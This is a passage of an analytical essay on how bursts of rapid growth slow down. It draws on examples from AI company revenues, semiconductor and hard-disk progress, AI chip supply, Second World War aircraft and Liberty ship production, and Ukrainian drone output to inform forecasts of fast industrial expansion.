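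They also found that growth rates follow a tent-shaped distribution instead of a bell curve, which makes extreme years far more common. If the standard deviation is 30 percentage points for firms with $100 million in sales, it is about 16 points for a firm of Anthropic's size in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's twelvefold growth over the next year would then be more than fifteen standard deviations from zero. Even under the tent-shaped distribution, only about one firm in five billion would grow that much in a given year. It is much more plausible that the old statistics didn't apply to what Anthropic was selling than that Anthropic was extraordinarily lucky.

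In *The Base Rate Book* (2016), Michael Mauboussin and colleagues at Credit Suisse grouped about a thousand of the world's largest listed companies from 1950 to 2015 by starting sales and counted how many grew at each rate over one, three, five and ten years. Average growth and the spread of growth rates both shrink as starting sales rise, and the spread also narrows over longer periods. An analyst can look up how often companies of a given size have achieved the growth that a company's managers promise. If none has, the promise is unusual, but it could still be possible if the company differs from those in the book.

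Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Daniel Halvarsson (2015) followed Swedish limited companies from 1997 to 2008 and compared their growth in successive three-year periods. Firms that grew very fast in one period were very unlikely to do so again in the next. Firms that had shed many jobs were more likely than others to become fast growers, so some of the bursts of growth were probably recoveries. Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok found a similar result for profits in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003). Among US listed companies over nearly half a century, long-term earnings growth persisted no more than would be expected by chance.

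The predictor claim is a poor fit for firms in general, as regression to the mean would suggest. But sales tend to be steadier than profits, and the Swedish study counted employees, so neither result rules out persistent revenue growth. Nvidia and OpenAI are examples of it. A forecaster has to look at why a company is growing to tell in advance whether its growth will last.

### What ends a burst

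A product can run out of customers. Gilead's drug cured hepatitis C, usually within a few months, so every successful treatment removed a buyer. Sales in the first years came from the many people who had been waiting for a cure, and later sales depended on the smaller number still to be found and treated.

AI companies are less likely to use up their market that way, since a satisfied customer tends to buy more. But their market is still limited. Burnham roughly estimated its size by assuming that AI products like those of 2025 make all work that can be done remotely 10 percent more productive, and that OpenAI collects a tenth of the gain. He put this work at about 20 percent of a $110 trillion world economy, which gives $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together already have a revenue run rate of about $130 billion. Another doubling would take them past Burnham's estimate, but better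 models have been making the market larger.

Other bursts come from one-time shocks to demand. Governments needed vaccines for whole populations in 2021 and far fewer once the emergency had passed. Cheniere's sales soared in 2022 mainly because gas became expensive, and they fell when the price did. The company didn't need to ship twice as much gas to double its revenue, so the burst shows very little about how quickly a company can expand a gas terminal.

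Competition seems to be OpenAI's main problem. Forlini cites the poor reception of its latest model and pressure from Google and Anthropic. Anthropic faces some competitive pressure too. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47, so they explain only a small part of the fall in growth from 144 percent.

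A shortage of computing power may explain more. In its prospectus, as quoted by Almazora, Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The company has been buying capacity at short notice, which costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. This was a main reason it returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's growth rate has an internal limit, because expansion needs managers who know the company and are used to working with one another. A firm can't hire such a team ready-made. Its existing managers have to train the newcomers, which leaves them less time to plan and run new projects. If each manager can train one newcomer every two years, the team can at most double every two years, however much money and demand there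 is. This sets no maximum size for the firm, because the newcomers eventually become trainers themselves.

Penrose's limit holds for a company that has to open shops or build cars, but it seems to constrain software sales much less. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to almost $13 million a year per employee. When an existing customer runs Claude twice as much, Anthropic needs more chips and electricity but hardly any more managers. The firms that supply its chips and data centres do have to build things, so some of the limit shifts to them.

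### A firm grows inside an economy

All of these companies grew by drawing on a much larger economy around them. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. It has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing. It can recruit engineers whom other companies trained, rent data centres that other companies built, and win customers from OpenAI. The world economy can't grow this way, though a single country can still borrow and recruit abroad. If one company's gain is another's loss, total output may not change.

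Revenue also overstates what a company adds to output. In the cloud example, if the provider's cut were $20, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and the provider $20, although the customer spent only $100. Anthropic also pays cloud companies for computing, and they buy chips from Nvidia, so part of the same money appears in the sales of three companies but is counted only once in economic output. Ehsan adds that some of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back to them as spending on their clouds, which makes it hard to know how much of that demand would exist without the investment.

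The size of the surrounding economy eventually limits even the fastest-growing company. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $87 million in January 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, which took a continuous growth rate of about 2.4 per year, or a doubling every three and a half months for almost three years. Another three years at that rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $110 trillion a year, as much as the world now produces annually.

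## Semiconductors: decades of steady doubling and shorter bursts

Companies that grow explosively usually slow down within a few years, but engineers have kept multiplying the number of components on chips for more than sixty years. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon holding many electronic components, mostly transistors, and the wiring between them. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of components per chip doubles at regular intervals. The interval has lengthened since he first described it.

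### From every year to every two years

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes a defect that ruins the circuit more likely. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. He had only six years of history to go on, but he also checked that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at existing line widths, so his forecast didn't depend on an invention.

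Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that maximum chip complexity had indeed roughly doubled every year since 1959. He then split the 65,000-fold increase into its sources. The table's last column converts his factors into continuous rates.

| Source of the increase, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 0.19 |
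| Finer lines | 32 | 0.22 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 0.29 |
| All three | about 65,000 | 0.69 |

Cleverness, the largest source of growth, had almost run out. It mainly meant wasting less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. The components in the newest memory chip of 1975 were about as close together as the line width allowed, with no separate contacts taking up space. Moore thought better packing could add another factor of four at most. He saw no such limit for chip area or line width, which together had been increasing the component count at 0.40 per year, enough to double it every 21 months. He predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

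That forecast held for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has 208 billion, an average of one doubling every 2.0 years. Moore based the forecast on which sources of growth still had room to continue. If he had instead extended the earlier trend of yearly doubling since 1959, he would have predicted about 350 million times as many transistors on a single piece of silicon as there are now.

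Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. If we count only one, the average growth rate from 1959 to 2024 is 0.39 per year, compared with 0.69 in the first sixteen years. The sustained-to-peak ratio is 0.56, and the long window is about four times the short one. OpenAI's revenue has almost the same ratio over windows in a similar proportion, but its burst lasted nine months, while the transistor burst lasted sixteen years.

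Chip area has since stopped growing as well, because the machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time. The number of transistors on Nvidia's largest single piece of silicon has doubled only every 3.1 years since 2012, when it was 7.1 billion. The industry's 2010 technology roadmap, cited in Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, forecast a slowdown to doubling about every three years. If two pieces joined in one package are counted as one chip, the doubling time is about two and a half years.

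### Two bursts around the year 2000

In the late 1990s the official US price index for microprocessors fell by more than half each year, a continuous rate of at least 0.69. This was partly because in the mid-1990s chipmakers began introducing a new generation of production technology every two years instead of about every three, as the economist Kenneth Flamm describes in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). Each generation roughly halves the area of a component. If the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, stays the same, the cost per component falls by 21 percent a year on the old schedule and by 29 percent on the new one.

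That change is far too small to explain why prices fell by half. Chips were also getting faster. The clock speed of Intel's best desktop processors rose sixteenfold, from 200 megahertz at the start of 1997 to 3.2 gigahertz by the middle of 2003. Profit margins also changed, and Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2008) found that these changes accounted for a considerable part of the swings in chip prices. Cutting margins lowers prices quickly, but a seller can't do it every year.

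Heat ended the rise in clock speed. Moore had pointed out in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This held only while engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the components. By about 2004 they couldn't lower it much further without letting current leak through transistors that were switched off. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz chip that year, and two decades later the clock speed of its fastest desktop processors was still not quite double the 2003 level. Transistor counts kept growing, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip.

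Researchers still disagree about how sharply the decline in chip prices slowed. The official index tracks the price of the same chip model from month to month. In the 1990s Intel cut the prices of older chips when it launched better ones, so the index captured the improvement. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018) that Intel later mostly stopped cutting the prices of older chips, so the index barely fell even though each new chip offered much more for the money. Their own index, which compares chips by performance, fell by more than 40 percent a year between the late 2000s and 2013. Flamm's estimates, however, show a marked slowdown after 2004. A forecaster could conclude from the official index that the burst had collapsed, but from the Byrne index that prices were still falling at perhaps three quarters of the peak rate.

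The burst in hard-disk storage is easier to measure because engineers can count the bits on a square inch of disk. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on fifty years of Moore's law, density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 to a trillion in 2015. That is a growth rate of 0.35 per year, or a doubling every two years, the same long-run pace as transistor counts.

Growth was much faster around 2000. In late 1997 IBM began selling drives with new read heads that used giant magnetoresistance, an effect in which a weak magnetic field causes a large change in electrical resistance. These heads could detect the fainter signals of smaller bits. Density rose from about 2.7 billion bits per square inch in 1997 to around 60 billion at the end of 2002, a rate of about 0.62 per year.

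It then became difficult to shrink the bits further. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. From 2005 manufacturers made bits somewhat smaller by standing the magnetised regions on end, but density grew at only about 0.22 per year from 2002 to 2015. The best drives of 2024 stored less than two trillion bits per square inch, so growth since 2015 has been below 0.08 per year.

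From 1997 to 2015, disk density grew at 0.33 per year, about half the peak rate and very close to the average since 1957. Extending the average rate of the previous forty years from 1997 would have overestimated density in 2015 by only about half. By 2002 the burst had raised the starting point, so extending the average rate since 1957 from there would have given a figure about nine times too high, and extending the rate of the previous five years would have given one about 200 times too high. The better heads quickly removed one obstacle, but engineers soon reached the next, so the heads seem to have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come more slowly.

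### The research that kept the pace steady

The steady doubling of transistor counts took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate roughly how many researchers the money could hire. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose about eighteenfold, or 6.8 percent a year, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year.

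Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor of eighteen, halving about once a decade. A research workforce the size of the industry's in 1971, working on the problems of 2014, would have raised transistor counts by about 2 percent a year, doubling them every 36 years.

The exact multiple depends on which companies' research is counted, since large electronics firms work on many things besides chips, and chip research also has aims other than density. But the estimate would have to be off by more than a factor of ten for there to have been no increase. The industry had to increase its research effort each year to keep the doubling time steady, though transistor counts alone would have looked like a stable natural trend. If research spending had stopped growing in 1990, the doubling time would have lengthened, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier curve.

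Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws a much more hopeful conclusion from similar history. It estimates that each doubling of all research inputs to computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is compatible with the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Over the 43 years they studied, transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, also a ratio of roughly five to one.

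The number of human researchers can't grow by 7 percent a year forever, so the doubling must eventually slow. If AI systems did the research, better chips would supply more researchers, and Forethought argues that the loop would speed up as long as each doubling of input brings more than one doubling of output. Setting aside human obstacles such as regulation, it estimates about a 65 percent chance that chip research alone could keep accelerating this way. The historical five-to-one figure is probably too high for that purpose, as Forethought acknowledges. It covers laboratories and test equipment as well as thinking, and less room for improvement remains than in 1971.

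### Better chips and more chips

Moore's law describes how good each chip is. The world's computing power also depends on how many chips factories make, and the number of chips has lately mattered more. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each designer sells and converts them into equivalents of the H100, the AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its estimates for Nvidia alone show the boom that followed ChatGPT.

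| Quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | 0.44 |
| October–December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | 0.96 |
| July–September 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |

In the first of these years Nvidia's quarterly output of computing power grew almost sixfold, although it sold only 2.7 times as many chips. The rest of the growth came from replacing an older chip with the H100, which is about three times as powerful. By the end of 2023 about 95 percent of Nvidia's AI chips were H100s or a close variant, so the company had nothing more to gain from upgrading until the next generation arrived. The average chip got weaker in 2024 because Nvidia sold many H20s, a much slower model that complied with US limits on exports to China.

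The industry as a whole followed the same pattern. According to Epoch AI in October 2026, its quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The logarithmic growth rate from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026 averages about 1.17 per year, which is 0.65 of the 2023 rate. The same ratio for Nvidia's revenue is 0.67 over a similar period. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in volume.

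In logarithmic terms, about three quarters of the growth came from higher spending and a quarter from more computing power per dollar. Spending on the chips for which Epoch AI has prices rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Computing power per dollar rose only 2.5-fold in that time.

Performance per dollar also improved in spurts. It rose by 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, for an average of 49 percent a year. Some of the longer-run improvement in chips came from a large gain that engineers could make only once, like the tight packing that Moore described in 1975. Designers made AI chips faster by having them calculate with less precise numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *What you need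 to know about AI chips* notes that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower.

The total stock of AI chips, as opposed to quarterly sales, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the latest annual figure, in Epoch AI's *AI chips* in November 2026, is 2.6-fold. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 2.25-fold growth a year, with chips getting 1.35 times as efficient and production growing 1.65-fold. Growth has slowed from its peak but is still faster than this forecast, which many readers thought aggressive. All these figures count chips sold, including some not yet installed in data centres.

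### Where the extra chips came from

An AI chip needs a processor made with the most advanced technology, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and packaging that joins them closely. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors and dominates the packaging. Its packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of newly shipped AI chips has been growing even faster, by 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

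Processor manufacturing capacity grows far more slowly. The trade association SEMI projects leading-edge capacity will grow by 14 percent a year. AI chip production could grow faster because it started from a small share of that capacity. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. They could double that 12 percent share three times by outbidding phone makers, without any new factories. Memory makers have likewise been shifting production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which raises the price of phones and computers.

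That reserve is shrinking. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take about 86 percent of the capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometre process by 2027, and that TSMC can't build enough new capacity for at least two years. Once AI chips take up nearly all of the most advanced capacity, the computing power sold each year can grow only through added capacity and more efficient chips. If capacity grows by 14 percent a year and efficiency by 35 percent, computing power sold would rise 1.5-fold annually, a continuous rate of 0.43, which is less than half the recent 0.92.

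New chip factories, called fabs, take years to build. In the 2010s, construction took an average of 918 days in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and the slow start of production, and that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years.

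Builders can start early, so a long construction time doesn't set a maximum growth rate on its own. But if the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be 46 times its present size in four years. The owners of a new fab would have to commit money today for a market that large, and most would rather wait and see. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to expand in steps, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about a year to the wait.

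### Would chips hold back a fast industrial expansion?

One reader raised this objection to Damon Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Commenting on Binder's first post, he said he had thought of advanced chip production as plausibly the main bottleneck, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be tricky. On balance he still expected a fast expansion, but he wanted to see the problem analysed.

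Binder replied that how fast the economy could grow from what exists today is a separate question from how fast it could grow with the same technology once its factories were in the best proportions for growth. His first post addresses only the second question. He argued that chip factories would be a small share of all equipment in an economy with those proportions, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long construction times. He added that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that one of his broader industry categories might hide a bottleneck. His figures assume that matching a human brain doesn't take vastly more computing power than current estimates suggest.

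The reader wasn't convinced. He thought it depended on whether a huge increase in spending could make up for the difficulty of scaling such a complex industry, and he suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another comment raised the possibility that only the most advanced chips are hard to scale, and that factories could quickly make many more of the older kinds. Older chips would use more electricity and silicon for the same work, but that might be acceptable in an economy short of computing power.

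In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer argues that chip production would still face a bottleneck even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed. He concludes that leading-edge capacity would grow by 17 or 18 percent a year over the next two or three years instead of 14. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and its suppliers need time to grind optics and assemble parts. Each test of a new process means sending real wafers through thousands of steps, which can take months. Robots wouldn't help much, in his view, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern fab except repairs.

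The engineer calls his figure for the speed-up "ultimately a guess". His 14 percent baseline is weak evidence of what the industry could do, because it reflects what chipmakers planned to build for the customers they expected. Nobody has yet offered them the returns that Binder's economy would. TSMC's packaging lines grew 2.6-fold in 2024 once customers were desperate for them, but packaging is much easier than printing the finest circuits, so this doesn't show that ASML could do the same. The engineer says he would change his mind if ASML went from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

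For the first few years of an expansion, the engineer and the sceptical reader have the better argument. Fabs that nobody has started building can't produce chips within two years, and AI companies have already bought up most of the spare capacity. Over a decade or more, Binder's answer looks stronger, because construction delays postpone growth but don't determine its final rate. That answer would fail if production of some essential input, such as ASML's optics, could not be scaled up at any price, but no one in the exchange offered evidence that such an input exists.

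## Industrial mobilization: how wartime production surged and slowed

Chipmakers expand cautiously because they can't be sure customers will still want the chips when a new factory opens. American manufacturers faced much less risk during the Second World War because the government paid for many of their factories and bought nearly everything they made. It also steered scarce metals towards them. Forecasters therefore use the war as an example of how fast heavy industry can grow when demand and money hardly limit it.

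### Aircraft

The US Army Air Forces counted the military aircraft that factories delivered each month, including some Canadian output that the US financed. The yearly totals from 1940 onward come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, and the 1939 figure comes from the aircraft industry's own statistics. Aircraft counts alone understate the growth because factories moved from light trainers to heavy bombers, so the table also shows total weight. The weights for 1941 to 1943 are sums of monthly figures from Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*. Those for 1940 and 1944 come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. All growth rates are continuous annual rates.

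| Year | Military aircraft | Growth | Weight, million pounds | Growth | Growth of total US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,200 | | | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 1.0 | 25 | | 0.08 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 1.17 | 89 | 1.29 | 0.16 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 0.90 | 316 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 0.58 | 761 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 0.11 | 1,101 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1945 | 45,377 (to August) | −0.39 (against the same months of 1944) | | | −0.01 |

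The number of aircraft produced grew fastest in 1941, when it more than tripled, and by 1944 the growth rate had fallen to about a tenth of its 1941 level. In the monthly figures, the peak came even earlier. Output rose from 255 aircraft in January 1940 to 1,013 in January 1941, and no later twelve-month period matched that fourfold increase. Growth was therefore fastest almost a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the US into the war. The largest absolute increase came in 1943, when annual output rose by nearly 38,000 aircraft, but from a much larger base.

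Between 1940 and 1944, the number of aircraft produced each year grew at an average logarithmic rate of 0.69 per year, or one doubling a year. The sustained-to-peak ratio, which divides the average growth rate over these four years by the rate in the best single year, is 0.59 by number of aircraft and 0.74 by weight.

Total US output never grew nearly this fast. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, inflation-adjusted output grew by about 19 percent in 1942, its best year. It rose 77 percent between 1940 and 1944, while aircraft output rose almost sixteenfold. Aircraft makers could grow so much faster because they took workers, metal and factory space from the rest of the economy. For example, carmakers stopped building cars for civilians in February 1942. The output figures are rougher than peacetime ones because statisticians had to decide what a bomber was worth relative to civilian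 goods, such as cars, that were no longer on sale.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a slow, plain cargo vessel that many yards could build from one standard design. The United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) lists deliveries and the average time yards took to build each ship.

| Year | Liberty ships delivered | Growth | Average building time |
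|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | | about 245 days |
| 1942 | 542 | 5.6 | 122 days in June, 55 in December |
| 1943 | 1,232 | 0.82 | 39 days in December |
| 1944 | 727 | −0.53 | |
| 1945 (to June) | 84 | | |

The growth rate for 1942 is meaningless because the yards had finished only two ships in the last weeks of 1941. The cargo capacity of all ships built for the Commission is a better measure of growth. It rose sevenfold in 1942 and 2.4-fold in 1943, then fell by about 15 percent in 1944.

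The drop in 1944 was mostly deliberate. The Commission signed no new Liberty contracts after April, and many yards switched to the faster Victory ship or to military transports, which carry little cargo for their size. The yards delivered slightly more in 1944 than in 1943 when measured by the weight of the ships themselves. Aircraft output also levelled off when the government no longer needed growth. It cancelled three new aluminium plants at the end of 1943, and producers cut back in 1944 because they feared making too much.

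The final plateau therefore doesn't show how far production could have risen. The earlier slowdown is better evidence of real limits, because growth in 1943 was already well below its peak by either measure, even though the armed forces still wanted more aircraft.

### Where the extra output came from

*The Production Record* estimates that between 1940 and 1944 the aircraft industry's floor space grew perhaps twelvefold, its workforce perhaps sixteenfold and the weight of its output 45-fold. These figures suggest that the larger workforce contributed most to the growth in output, although *The Production Record* concludes that new production techniques did. According to Levenson, the average working week in airframe plants, which assemble the body of the aircraft, lengthened from about 42 hours to 47, or by 11 percent. Output per hour must then have risen about 2.5-fold, since 16 × 1.11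 × 2.5 is roughly 45. In logarithmic terms, extra workers account for about 73 percent of the growth, higher output per hour for 24 percent and longer hours for 3 percent.

The aircraft industry grew from at most 100,000 workers in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. It could hire so many partly because about 15 percent of the American labour force was unemployed in 1940, compared with about 1 percent in 1944. Women made up 5 percent of airframe workers in January 1942 and 40 percent in August 1944. A country can draw on these reserves of workers only once. Airframe plants added 49,500 workers in December 1942, but only about 19,000 a month in 1943, as labour became scarce and the plants filled the jobs they needed to fill.

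Longer hours and extra shifts also provide only a one-time gain. A week has 168 hours, so a factory that runs a single 40-hour shift can multiply its operating time by at most 4.2. Growth models that assume factories run around the clock already include this gain. Shipyards gained much less. In January 1943, yards building new ships had 45 workers on the second shift and 20 on the third for every 100 on the first, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. The later shifts therefore added about 65 percent to the labour using the same docks and cranes. Yards soon gave up part of the gain from weekend work when the Maritime Commission ordered a six-day week from January 1944. Sunday staffing in its yards fell from 61 percent of the weekday level to 5 percent.

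Converting existing plants worked best for aircraft engines, because engine plants are essentially giant machine shops, which carmakers knew how to run. Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash built Pratt & Whitney engines, and Packard built the Rolls-Royce Merlin. When employment in engine plants peaked, half of the workers had managers from the car industry. Airframes were harder. Ford set up a full assembly line for B-24 bombers at Willow Run in Michigan, but the plant delivered only 24 in 1942. It delivered 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, after more help from aircraft companies than Ford had expected to need. The United States had only one car industry to convert, so by 1945 it could not have repeated the gain.

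A country can keep building new factories as long as it can supply them. The number of plants making complete airframes rose from 21 in January 1940 to 54 in December 1942, and the number of yards able to build ocean-going ships rose from 10 in 1937 to 40 at the end of 1941. But each new plant needed machine tools, which were scarce. A bomber plant in Omaha that should have been fully equipped by January 1942 had only half its tools by then. Aluminium was also scarce until mid-1943.

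The time needed to build up management teams was also among the main limits on the speed of the expansion, according to a study quoted in *The Production Record*. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. That is about one doubling a year, twice the pace in the earlier example of Penrose's limit on how fast managers can train newcomers. The companies grew this fast by breaking skilled work into simple tasks and by borrowing from the limited supply of executives in other industries.

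### What learning can and can't sustain

Practice made shipbuilders much faster. At the nine yards that built at least 100 Liberty ships, the first ten ships took an average of 1,067,000 hours of work each, and the 91st to 100th took 540,000. Each time a yard doubled the total number of ships it had built, the labour needed per ship fell by about 15 percent. One of the best yards needed 1,009,000 hours per ship at the start, 544,000 as it approached its hundredth ship, 301,000 near its two-hundredth and 275,000 near its three-hundredth.

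Hours per ship still fell by 9 percent between the 200th ship and the 300th, although cumulative output grew by only about 0.6 of a doubling. Learning slows because each doubling takes longer. A yard that delivers ten ships a month needs one month to go from 10 ships to 20 and ten months to go from 100 to 200.

A short calculation shows what this means for long-run growth. If each doubling cuts labour per ship by 15 percent, output per worker grows about 0.24 times as fast as the total number of ships ever built. Let g be a steady growth rate of output and n the growth rate of the workforce. When output grows steadily, the total ever built grows at the same rate, so

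g = n + 0.24g, which gives g = n ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3n

If the workforce grows at 0.10 per year, output grows at 0.13. If the workforce stops growing, output keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and its growth rate g falls towards zero. Learning at this rate can magnify growth from other sources, but it can't sustain exponential growth alone.

### The dispute over wartime productivity

Even the 15 percent probably overstates the effect of learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson used National Archives records to show that yards had kept investing in equipment during the war, while earlier studies had treated their capital as roughly fixed. He found that as much as half of the gain previously attributed to learning came from this extra capital. If the same correction applies here, the multiplier in the calculation drops from 1.3 to about 1.14. The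 Bureau of Labor Statistics had already noticed that the yards with the lowest hours had plenty of land and cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20. With these cranes, workers could assemble whole deckhouses on land before laying the keel.

Thompson also used records of cracked hulls to test whether yards had saved time by building worse ships. He found that they had, although this explains much less of the gain than capital does. Few of the cracks were disastrous. A congressional committee reported in 1944 that only 5 of 2,570 Liberty ships had been lost because their structure failed.

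Estimates differ on how quickly the Liberty yards forgot what they had learned. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that only about 3 percent of a yard's knowledge would remain after a year without production. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the archive data to account for changes in the mix of ships and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. In a long expansion, a yard that forgot most of its skills each year would have to keep relearning them just to maintain its productivity.

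Output per worker in aircraft plants rose unevenly. Levenson calculates that the weight of aircraft delivered per employee rose from 21 pounds a month in January 1941 to 46 in July 1942. It fell to 38 by January 1943, after many new workers joined, then climbed to 96 by May 1944. At Boeing's Seattle plant, for example, the labor needed to build each B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later.

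Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) tests whether high demand caused such gains. Plants that improve for other reasons may attract more orders, so simply comparing plants could confuse cause and effect. Ilzetzki digitised wartime records of individual aircraft production lines and used changes in military strategy, which shifted orders from one type of aircraft to another for reasons unrelated to any plant's efficiency. Extra demand raised productivity, mainly in plants already close to capacity. These plants changed their production methods, outsourced more work and took steps to reduce absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity had less reason to change because they could use that capacity to meet the extra demand.

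The economic historian Alexander Field is much more pessimistic about manufacturing as a whole. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), he finds that total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) fell in manufacturing during the war and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941. Factories had to switch from products they had made for years to unfamiliar ones, and then back again. Shortages left machines and workers idle, and managers hoarded materials in case supplies stopped. Skills learned during the war, such as how to build bombers, were also of limited use to a company that returned to making refrigerators.

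Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Suppose a skilled car worker moves to an aircraft plant and at first works at 40 percent of his old efficiency, then improves to 80 percent. The aircraft plant's productivity has doubled, but the worker is still less productive than he was before the war. The aircraft plant's gain is useful for forecasting how fast one product can scale up. Forecasting a whole economy also requires counting what the worker stopped producing, so Field's evidence is more relevant there.

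### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has expanded production of drones, a much simpler product, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Most are small first-person-view models, which a pilot steers through a video link. Ukraine made very few of them at the start of the war. By December 2023 officials reported output of about 50,000 a month, and President Volodymyr Zelensky had set a target of one million drones for 2024. Ukraine made roughly 2.2 million that year, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. If producers met that plan, output doubled again, at a continuous growth rate of about 0.7 per year. Officials have since quoted higher figures for capacity, but those are what factories could make if the state had the money to buy it all.

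Ukrainian producers began by assembling drones in small workshops, without having to wait for large factories. Many of the motors, cameras and flight controllers came from Chinese factories that already mass-produced them for hobbyists and camera drones. That supply let a tiny industry grow quickly, much as AI chip designers could grow by taking over capacity that phone makers had used.

The worldwide figures are much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that world production of first-person-view drones grew 1.11-fold a year before the war and 1.32-fold a year afterwards. The national and worldwide figures can both be accurate, because even very fast growth in one country adds only modestly to a total that is already large.

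### Using past surges to forecast robots

Denain and Rivière use surges like these to forecast robot production. Their estimates for 2025 show how different the starting points are.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
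| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

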